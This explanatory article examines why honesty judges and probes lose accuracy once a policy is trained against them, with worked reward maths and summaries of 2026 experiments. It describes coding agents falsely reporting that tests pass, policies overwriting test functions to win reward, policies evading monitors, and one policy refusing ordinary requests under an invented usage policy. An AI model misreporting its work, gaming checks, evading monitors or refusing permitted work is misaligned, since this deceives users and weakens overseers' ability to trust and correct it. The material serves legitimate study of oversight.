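# Re-validating honesty judges after a policy has been trained against them

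## What is an honesty judge, and how does it enter training?

An honesty judge is a system that scores a language model's output for lying. It may be a second language model instructed to do this, or a small classifier. Developers can use the scores only to monitor a model, or they can also use them in training, so that the model loses reward each time the judge flags a lie. This training may make the model honest, but it may also leave the model lying in ways that the judge misses, in which case the judge's earlier test results no longer describe how well it works. Re-validation means measuring the judge's errors again on output from the trained model.

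In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. A transcript is the full record of one task it performs: the request, any reasoning the model writes down, the commands it runs and their results, and its closing message. For example, suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to fix a bug. The agent changes the code and runs forty tests. Three fail, but its closing message reads "all tests pass". The judge should flag this transcript.

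Coding agents often misreport their work in practice. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 16,118 episodes from 20,574 real coding sessions in which a developer pushed back against the agent. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, sometimes by claiming that tests had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise, and that share grew over time. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. One agent filtered out all of a code checker's output except a line saying that 236 files had been checked, then reported "All clean"; a later run found a formatting error. *AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. In four of the six unsupported reports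 on newly created agents, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

None of these figures is a count of lies. A lie is a false statement that the model believes to be false, the definition used in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. In that paper's example, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. Yang and colleagues count any claim about the work that is false or that the records do not support, whatever the agent believed. An agent that reports success because it misread the test log has made a mistake, whereas one that reports success after correctly reading the three failures has lied. The closing message is the same in both cases, so labelling lies is a separate problem from identifying false or unsupported claims.

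### What a judge reads

Some judges read only what is visible from outside the policy. A judge given only the closing message has no way to check whether "all tests pass" is true, so a useful judge of this kind also gets the record of commands and results. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, on the language model GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the evidence for it.

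Other judges also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. The agent in the example might have written there that three tests still fail and that the user wants to be finished. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge and gave it both the reasoning and the answer. They removed the opening instructions so that the judge could not see an order to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a flag.

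A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes a transcript. A probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a probe on activations from the middle layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. Probes are attractive because a lie may leave a trace inside the model even when the wording is flawless. However, Cundy and Gleave found that their probe still relied partly on the syntax of the response.

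### Testing a judge before training

The usual test is static. Someone collects transcripts, labels each one honest or lying, runs the judge over them and counts. With invented numbers for 1,000 transcripts from the coding agent:

| | Judge flags it | Judge lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Honest | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of lies that the judge flags, 170 of 200, or 85%. The miss rate is the share of lies that it doesn't flag, 15%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest transcripts that the judge flags, 40 of 800, or 5%. The undetected lie rate is the share of all transcripts that contain a lie the judge missed, 30 of 1,000, or 3%. This last rate depends on how often the policy lies as well as on the judge, and it comes closest to what a user of the agent would care about.

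Measured this way against human labels, FaithDetector had a recall of 86.98% on unfaithful claims and a false-alarm rate of about 2.2%. The same underlying model caught 59.71% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues also report a precision, the share of flags that are correct, of 90.93%. Precision depends on how common lies are, even when the judge stays the same. The judge in the table has a precision of 81% (170 of 210 flags). If only 20 of the 1,000 transcripts were lies, a judge with the same recall and false-alarm rate would raise 17 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, and its precision would drop to 26%.

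Most judges produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn lie gets a more suspicious score than a randomly drawn honest transcript, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

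A judge can keep a fair AUC and still be nearly useless at its chosen threshold. Cooney and colleagues tested one established type of probe on models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and deny it. The probe's AUC was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest transcripts let through, was 0.52. Chance is 0.5 for both measures. The scores still helped distinguish lying from honesty, but Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary conversations, and it was in the wrong place for these models.

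"False positive" means different things in different papers. Cundy and Gleave count "deceptive" as the positive class, so their false positive is an honest response that is flagged as deceptive. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, and Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, count "accepted" as positive, so their false positive is a bad answer that the judge accepts, and their false positive rate is a miss rate in the sense above. When Zhou reports a false positive rate of 0.65 for a judge before training, that judge misses 65% of the wrong answers. Zhou and Wang also study whether answers to maths problems are correct, and a model can give a wrong answer in their experiments without lying.

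### Turning a verdict into a reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, and a program or a model assigns that output a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more probable. Over thousands of repetitions, this favours whatever earns reward, whether or not the developer intended it. This is already a worry for coding agents, even without a judge. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that credits a stated success without checking the records rewards the agent for reporting success rather than for doing the work.

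The simplest way to bring in an honesty judge is to subtract its score:

R = R_task − λ · J(transcript)

R_task is the task reward, J is the judge's score, here between 0 and 1, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 2, and the task grader gives 1 to a report of success that it cannot refute and 0 to an admission of failure. A false "all tests pass" that the judge scores at 0.9 earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. An honest admission with a judge score of 0 earns 0. A false report that the judge scores at 0.1 earns 0.8, more than the admission.

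Figures from a static test may not show how large λ has to be, because training can change which lies the policy tells. If the judge outputs only yes or no, the average penalty is λ times the recall for a lie and λ times the false-alarm rate for an honest report. Lying raises the expected total reward when its gain in task reward exceeds λ × (recall − false-alarm rate), which is 0.8λ for the judge in the table. With λ at 2, the threshold is 1.6, so a lie that gains 1 should earn less on average than an honest report. But the 85% recall is an average over lies that the judge nearly always catches and lies that it nearly always misses, and training can move the policy towards the lies it misses.

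Many of the experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less so. Wang's runs used eight answers per problem. A smaller group of four reports from the coding agent might contain one lie that the judge misses (reward 0.8), two honest admissions (0 each) and one lie that the judge catches (−0.8). The mean is 0, the standard deviation is about 0.57, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so only the undetected lie is reinforced. If all four reports had been admissions, their rewards would have been equal and the group would not have pushed the policy in any direction.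 The policy therefore has to happen to produce an undetected lie before training can reinforce it.

Developers often add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Cundy and Gleave subtract β · KL from the reward; Wang trained without a KL penalty. Here KL measures how much the policy's next-word probabilities have drifted from those of a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty doesn't measure honesty, but it helps keep the policy honest if the reference model is mostly honest, because drifting away from the reference lowers the reward.

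### Where the judge sits

GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it rewards answers generated by the current policy. A new way of lying can therefore appear during training and be rewarded. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy. It uses a fixed set of response pairs, each with one response marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The policy generates no responses during training, so it has much less opportunity to discover what a judge misses.

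Experiments also differ in whether the judge is part of the reward. In Wang's experiments, the judge's score is the entire reward. Cundy and Gleave used their probe only to help label the preference data. They trained it on 5% of a dataset of paired truthful and deceptive responses, where "deceptive" means that the preceding context directly contradicts the response. For the rest of the data, they simulated two groups of labellers. Responses flagged by the probe went to expensive labellers, who recognise deception and prefer the truth, and unflagged responses went to cheap labellers, who prefer the deceptive answer. Truth was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2, so the simulated labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. For the GRPO runs, they trained another model to predict these preferences and used it to supply the reward. Cundy stressed in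 *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk on the same work, that the probe was never part of the reward function.

Moving the judge out of the reward makes the pressure indirect but doesn't remove it. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that a lie the probe misses still earns the highest reward in this scheme. They add that giving human labellers a deception alarm, which looks harmless, amounts to the same procedure.

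OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different arrangement, tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a frontier model. The model first answers the user and then, on request, writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. Confession training rewards the coding agent for admitting afterwards that three tests failed, whereas the penalised reward marks it down for a suspected lie.

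Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess. As worded, the figure is closer to an undetected lie rate than a miss rate, so it would also be low for a model that seldom misbehaved. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion, in which case they were not lies.

In a further experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the policy's main answers and its confessions. The policy learned to exploit the weak judge in its main answers, which that judge rated increasingly highly while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is easier to produce than a fabricated one that stays consistent when the judge examines it. It calls this a key assumption and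 describes the work as a proof of concept done with limited computation and data.

### Honesty and evasion

Suppose the coding agent has now been trained with the penalty, and the judge flags 40 of 1,000 fresh transcripts, down from 210. The agent may have stopped lying, in which case all 40 flags are false alarms. Or the agent may be evading the judge. For example, 250 of the transcripts could contain lies, of which the judge catches 10, and the other 30 flags could be false alarms. The false-alarm rate is 4% in both cases, but with evasion the miss rate has risen from 15% to 96%, and the undetected lie rate from 3% to 24%.

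Cundy and Gleave got honest policies from some GRPO runs and policies that deceived in more than 85% of their responses from others, depending on settings such as the probe's recall and the strength of the KL penalty. To find out which of the two has happened, a developer needs fresh transcripts from the trained policy, with labels that do not come from the judge. The number of flags does not distinguish the two outcomes, and neither does a second run over the old test set, where an unchanged judge will again catch 170 of the same 200 lies.

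## Why does accuracy on an old test set say so little after training?

The judge's 85% recall in the coding-agent example is an average over kinds of lie that it catches at very different rates. Lies it misses earn more reward than lies it catches, so training against the judge makes them a larger share of the lies the policy tells. The old average therefore no longer describes the new output.

In symbols, let π(y) be the probability that a policy π produces the output y in response to some prompt. Let m(y) be 1 if y is a lie that the judge does not flag, and 0 otherwise. The undetected lie rate is

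U(π) = Σ π(y) · m(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. A static test estimates this sum for π0, the policy before training. The trained policy has different probabilities, and transcripts collected from π0 cannot show what they are. The formula also assumes that m stays fixed. If the judge is a probe on the activations of the policy in training, m can change too, because the same words may come with different activations.

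### Which outputs become more likely

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π0(y))

R(y) is the whole reward for an output, including the judge's penalty, and the second sum is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Merging the two sums gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / (π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β)))

The product π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Let Z be their total. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

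π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. It also shows that without the KL term, all the probability goes to the output or outputs with the highest reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for sequences of states, so the result covers an agent's whole transcript as well as a single answer.

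The factor exp(R(y)/β) depends on an output's reward, not on how common the output was before training. If undetected lies earn the most reward, training multiplies their frequency the most, even if they were rare. Because the factor is exponential, a modest difference in reward becomes a very large difference in frequency when β is small.

### A worked example

Suppose that before training, 80% of the policy's outputs are honest, 18% are lies that the judge catches and 2% are lies that it misses, so its recall is 90%. For simplicity, suppose also that the judge raises no false alarms. Honest outputs earn a reward of 1, caught lies −1 and missed lies 2, the values in Cundy and Gleave's labelling scheme.

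At β = 1, the three groups have weights of 0.80 × e = 2.175, 0.18 × e⁻¹ = 0.066 and 0.02 × e² = 0.148. Each group's new share is its weight divided by the total, 2.389. At β = 0.25, the exponents are four times as large.

| | Honest | Caught lies | Missed lies | All lies | Recall on new output | Recall on old test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 18% | 2% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
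| β = 1 | 91.0% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 31% | 90% |
| β = 0.25 | 42.3% | 0.003% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 0.006% | 90% |

A developer who reran the old test after training at β = 0.25 would still measure 90% recall, even though the judge now catches about one lie in 18,000.

The policy does not have to change much for this to happen. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.14 nats at β = 1 and 1.7 nats at β = 0.25 (a nat is the unit of KL when using natural logarithms). In two set-ups without a KL penalty, Wang measured 5 to 16 nats per answer by the time the judge's errors had clearly grown.

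### Falling recall and rising undetected lies

In the β = 1 row, the drop in recall from 90% to 31% does not by itself indicate a failure, because the policy now lies in 9% of its outputs instead of 20%. Recall fell because the penalty removed most of the lies that the judge catches.

Recall depends only on the ratio of missed lies to caught lies. Training multiplies that ratio by exp(3/β), where 3 is the reward for a missed lie minus the reward for a caught one. The reward for honesty doesn't affect the ratio, so any penalty that makes caught lies less frequent tends to lower recall, even if the policy tells no more missed lies than before.

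Undetected lies earn 1 more in reward than honest outputs here, so training multiplies the ratio of undetected lies to honest outputs by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25. The ratio starts at 1 to 40, so undetected lies become more common than honest outputs once β falls below about 0.27.

The two effects separate completely if a missed lie earns 1, the same as an honest output, and β stays at 0.25. The policy then ends up honest 97.6% of the time, and almost all of its remaining lies are missed. Total lying has dropped from 20% to 2.4%, while the undetected lie rate has barely moved. The judge's recall is only 0.3%, which on its own would make the run look like a failure, although training did nearly everything that a penalty from this judge could do.

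Low recall after training therefore does not by itself show that training failed, and anyone who reports it should also report the undetected lie rate. Even then, whether the β = 1 run helped users depends on how the developer uses the judge. If nobody acts on the flags, training cut the lies users receive from 20 to 9 per 100 outputs. If the developer blocked every flagged output both before and after training, it raised the lies users receive from 2 to about 6 per 100 outputs the policy produced.

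### How far can the undetected lie rate rise?

There is a simple upper limit. Suppose that no output becomes more than W times as likely as it was before training. Then

U(π) = Σ π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y)) · m(y) ≤ W · U(π0)

and the undetected lie rate grows at most W-fold. In the worked example W is 3.1 at β = 1 and 28.9 at β = 0.25. Both limits are exact there, because missed lies are the outputs that grow fastest.

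If training reaches the optimum, a developer can calculate an upper bound on W in advance. Z is at least exp(R̄/β), where R̄ is the starting policy's average reward, so W is at most exp((R_max − R̄)/β). In the example, R̄ is 0.66. At β = 1, the bound is W ≤ 3.8, which gives an undetected lie rate of at most 7.6%, not far above the true 6.2%. At β = 0.25, the bound is W ≤ 213, which doesn't rule out any rate.

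Capping the reward helps for the same reason. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with methods that steer a model's output during generation, without retraining. Strong steering towards an uncapped reward raised the reward while GPT-4's ratings of the answers fell. With the reward capped at 2 per token, this did not happen even under strong steering.

In real training runs, developers rarely know W. They can compute the ratio for a given transcript by running it through both models, but W is the largest ratio over every possible output, and the outputs whose probability grew most may be ones the old policy almost never wrote. A measured KL divergence gives only a minimum for W. KL is the average of log(π/π0) over the trained policy's outputs, so at least one output has become at least e^KL times as likely. At 5 nats, the low end of Wang's measurements,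 W is at least 148, and the bound is useless for any judge whose undetected lie rate was above 0.7% before training.

Much of that growth may be harmless. A policy that settles on one of a thousand equivalent phrasings makes that phrasing far more likely without becoming less honest. The important quantity is how much the total probability of the lies the judge misses has grown, and measuring it requires fresh labels.

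Importance weighting reuses the old test set by weighting each transcript by π(y)/π0(y). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this technique to the training of reward models. The weighting works well when the ratios are moderate, but when some run into the hundreds or thousands, a handful of transcripts determines the result. The result also leaves out any kind of lie that is absent from the old set.

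### What a low error rate guarantees

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines the general problem in terms of regret, the true reward that a policy gives up compared with the best available policy. A reward model with sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. The paper shows that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

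The worked example behaves similarly. If the missed lies are reduced to one output in 1,000 and β is lowered to 0.1, they still grow to more than 95% of the output.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives a more reassuring result. It compares a policy trained on an imperfect reward with one trained on the true reward, at the same KL penalty β. If both rewards are bounded, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the typical size of the reward error, measured on the starting policy's outputs. An honesty judge with few enough errors is therefore safe at a given β. However, the constant depends on β, and the paper also shows that the loss is governed by exp(error/β). If a fixed judge has any blind spot that gives dishonest answers extra reward, a low enough β will lead the policy to exploit it.

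In the example, the reward is wrong only for missed lies, which earn 2 instead of −1. A perfect judge would cut lying to 3.3% at β = 1 and to less than 0.01% at β = 0.25. Lowering β, which weakens the KL penalty, improves the outcome with a perfect judge but makes it much worse with this one.

The same tension appears without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that, in an unfavourable case, this method's regret is at least proportional to ε · √N, where ε is the reward model's error. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the same reward model scores the chosen answer above an ordinary one in N out of N + 1 comparisons. With N = 99, that is a 99% win rate, whatever the regret.

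Staying close to the starting policy does not always help either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and be no more useful than before. Bounded rewards, such as an honesty judge's score between 0 and 1, rule this case out. But missed lies still reach 58% of the output in the worked example, where the rewards are also bounded.

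### Goodhart's law and the first measurements

Researchers usually introduce this subject with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, but this familiar wording came later.

Later work on language models builds on measurements from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-N. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

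With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Past the peak, further optimisation does harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000 and confirmed its prediction for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before harm began.

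They also considered why the gold score falls. Under their assumptions, random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because noise slows the rise in true quality but doesn't reverse it. They mainly attribute the fall to outputs outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after extra length stops improving the answers.

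In the worked example, every kind of output was already in the test set and only the proportions changed, so a careful developer could have looked at the missed lies beforehand. A new kind of lie that appears during training will not be in the old test set. Wang considers the maths experiments to be like the worked example, with the policy exploiting errors that the judges made from the start. The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training and between 47% and 99% late in training.

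Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The developer still has to decide how much KL to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons used to train the proxy and a KL budget of K, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). A sensible budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more. Both studies measured the general quality of responses, so their constants don't apply to lying.

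Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out data resist optimisation about equally well, even if they differ in size and training data. An old test score may therefore still help a developer choose between judges, even though it can't show what the chosen judge's recall will be after training.

### When the argument fails

The argument applies only if the judge misses some lies, which is certain if its test recall is below 100% and still possible if its recall is perfect. A judge that misses 1.5% of lies has about a 5% chance of catching all 200 in a test. If 20% of the policy's outputs are lies, as in the worked example, such a judge starts with an undetected lie rate of 0.3%. Under the formula, that rate rises to 17% at β = 0.25.

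The policy must also be able to find the missed lies. The formula assumes it can, because it describes the end point of perfect optimisation. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes a similar point about methods such as best-of-N, which work only if the starting policy already gives high-reward responses a reasonable probability. If 2% of outputs are missed lies, about 15% of GRPO groups of eight will contain at least one. But if the policy tells a particular lie once in a million outputs, each of Wang's shorter runs, which drew 9,600 answers, would have about a 1% chance of producing it even once, unless training makes it more likely along the way. At β = 0.05 the formula nevertheless predicts that this lie would make up almost all of the policy's output.

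Even for common outputs, training tends to stop short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible trade-off between reward and KL on a summarisation task and a safety task. GRPO and PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm) stayed well below it at every KL level the researchers tested, while best-of-N came close.

A lie that the detector misses benefits the policy only if the reward reflects the miss. Cundy and Gleave's reward model had to learn from labelled examples which lies would go undetected. At their default β of 0.1, the formula predicts that missed lies would grow from one in 1,000 outputs to a large majority, although the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Yet at about 91% detector recall, their policies stayed mostly honest over a range of β, whereas at about 70% recall, a weaker KL penalty led to more deception.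 Their explanation for the high-recall result is that the reward model did not pick up on the few undetected lies in its training data. When they gave it access to the true rewards, deception generally increased at the same recall. They expect larger reward models to need fewer examples, so this protection may weaken with scale.

Finally, lying has to bring more reward than honesty. For the coding agent, that depends on the task grader. If the grader reruns the tests, a false "all tests pass" gets no extra reward, and undetected lies should stay close to their original share of the output even if recall falls almost to zero. A developer can get some idea of this before training by comparing the average total reward of the missed lies in the test set with that of the honest transcripts. The coding-agent example has only 30 missed lies to compare, and they can't represent kinds of lies the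 policy hasn't told yet.

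## Does a judge that scores well beforehand hold up during training?

In five experiments from 2026, judges that read text became worse at telling good output from bad while a policy was trained against them, including some judges that had scored well on tests beforehand. How much they declined depended partly on how good they were at the start, but even judges with nearly identical starting scores performed very differently by the end.

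Three of the experiments counted wrong maths answers that the judge accepted, one counted programs that tampered with their own tests, and one measured the general quality of responses. None counted lies in the strict sense. A policy has the same incentive to get past an honesty judge, but the error rates may be quite different for lies.

### Judges of widely different quality

Wang compared the most judges. Two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, against eight judges in 12 pairings. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, and then left it there. The smaller policy trained against seven of the judges:

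| Judge | AUC before training | Miss rate before training | Miss rate in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |

The judge that started best also finished best, and the three weakest ended up accepting more than nine in ten wrong answers. To compare judges that start from different miss rates, Wang divides the rise in each judge's miss rate by the largest rise possible. Qwen 7B's miss rate rose from 16% to 47%, which is 37% of the possible 84 points. Across all 12 judge-policy pairs, this depth of exploitation has a rank correlation of −0.69 with starting AUC, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Some pairs share a judge or a policy, so the interval understates the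 uncertainty. The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen 7B. Without its two pairs, the published values give a correlation of −0.45, which cannot be distinguished from zero with ten pairs.

The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but the policies did not get much better at maths. With Qwen 3B as the judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 25%. With OLMo 1B as the judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. No judge-policy pair gained more than four percentage points in accuracy at any checkpoint.

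To check whether the training recipe could improve accuracy, Wang repeated it with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it had failed to improve when trained against them. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is compatible with no gain, so its failure to improve may have had other causes. But its accuracy did not fall with true rewards, as it had with several of the judges.

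The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220, the first error was usually a wrong plan for the problem (127) or a slip in arithmetic (54). One solution got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and Qwen 7B scored it 0.82 out of 1. Someone reading such answers would have no reason to suspect that the policy was exploiting a judge.

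This is a small study by a single author, who states that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under the author's direction. It covers one task, with two to four runs per pair and no judge larger than 8 billion parameters. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first.

### Judges with matching scores

Before training, Qwen 3B, Llama 8B and OLMo 7B had AUCs within 0.015 of each other, and each rejected 72% or 73% of wrong answers. Late in training, Llama 8B rejected 24% of wrong answers and OLMo 7B rejected 11%.

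The same thing happened with much larger judges. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. The environment had a loophole: the policy could replace the function that tested its code and so receive full marks for a wrong solution. A pass earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag from the judge cost 3. The judge's instructions described this kind of cheating in general terms without mentioning the loophole. Each set-up had ten runs of 400 steps. Before training, the researchers tested four judges on 1,577 labelled responses:

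| Judge | AUC | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.909 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.884 | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.838 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.820 | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% |

Wong and colleagues describe the four as similar, which is fair for accuracy but less so for recall. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B match closely on every measure. With the loophole closed, policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, and those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. In general, judges that rank higher on a general capability index lost less accuracy during training, though the researchers want to see more judges tested before relying on this. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

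Judges that had learned from the same teacher differed even more. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in place of people as a "gold" judge of response quality, as Gao and colleagues had done with a large reward model. The gold judge scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then trained policies against those smaller models for up to 1,200 steps. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers measured agreement with the gold judge by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 for a perfect match on their scale.

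| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, given marking criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 85.1 | Never became high |
| 4B, reasoning, trained also on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
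| 8B, reasoning, trained also on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Nearly all the policies eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge they trained against. Among the judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the fall in the gold score and allowed a higher peak, but all of them eventually failed, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. The two 4B reasoning judges had opposite results, although their agreement differed by less than one point. Agreement also ranked the judges incorrectly, since the 14B judge without reasoning had higher agreement than the better of the two 4B judges.

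Fine-tuning may explain part of this. Before fine-tuning on the gold judge's scores, the 14B model's agreement was only 41.7. Fine-tuning made the judges perform similarly on responses like those in the training data, but not equally robust to the new responses the policies later produced.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Two judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easily a policy can exploit their errors. Wong and colleagues showed this by randomly flipping some of the true labels to create artificial judges with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. These judges' errors follow no pattern, so the policy cannot find a kind of response that escapes detection more often than another. The artificial judges with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as a real judge and an activation probe that had been at least as accurate before training.

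With the 90% judge, cheating earns 3.5 points but incurs a 3-point penalty nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, because the policy solved roughly 35% of problems at the stage when cheating usually takes off. The policy cannot raise the 0.8 by rewording its response. With a real judge, however, a kind of cheating that the judge nearly always misses earns close to the full 3.5 points.

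This experiment shows that developers need to know how a judge's misses are distributed as well as how many there are. A judge that misses 15% of lies of every kind is safer to train against than one that misses 5% overall but nearly all lies of one kind. Developers could not use the experiment's judge itself, because no real judge makes purely random errors.

Qwen3 235B's misses did follow patterns, and the policies' cheating changed accordingly. In runs with this judge, 29% of cheating responses included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without any judge. In about 2% of the cheating responses with this judge, the replacement test function printed "All tests passed!", which never happened without the judge. This is the closest behavior in these experiments to the coding agent's false report. Each of these features correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors,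 so none explains much of the evasion by itself.

### Errors that spread to other judges

The reasoning judges that looked successful in the experiment by Liu and colleagues had also failed. The researchers read the outputs and found that the Llama 8B policy with the high gold scores had stopped answering ordinary requests. When asked for an essay on habits worth changing, it refused, cited an invented usage policy that forbade the request, and praised its own refusal. It did this consistently across more than 100 outputs. The gold judge rated these refusals highly, even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to describe the trick.

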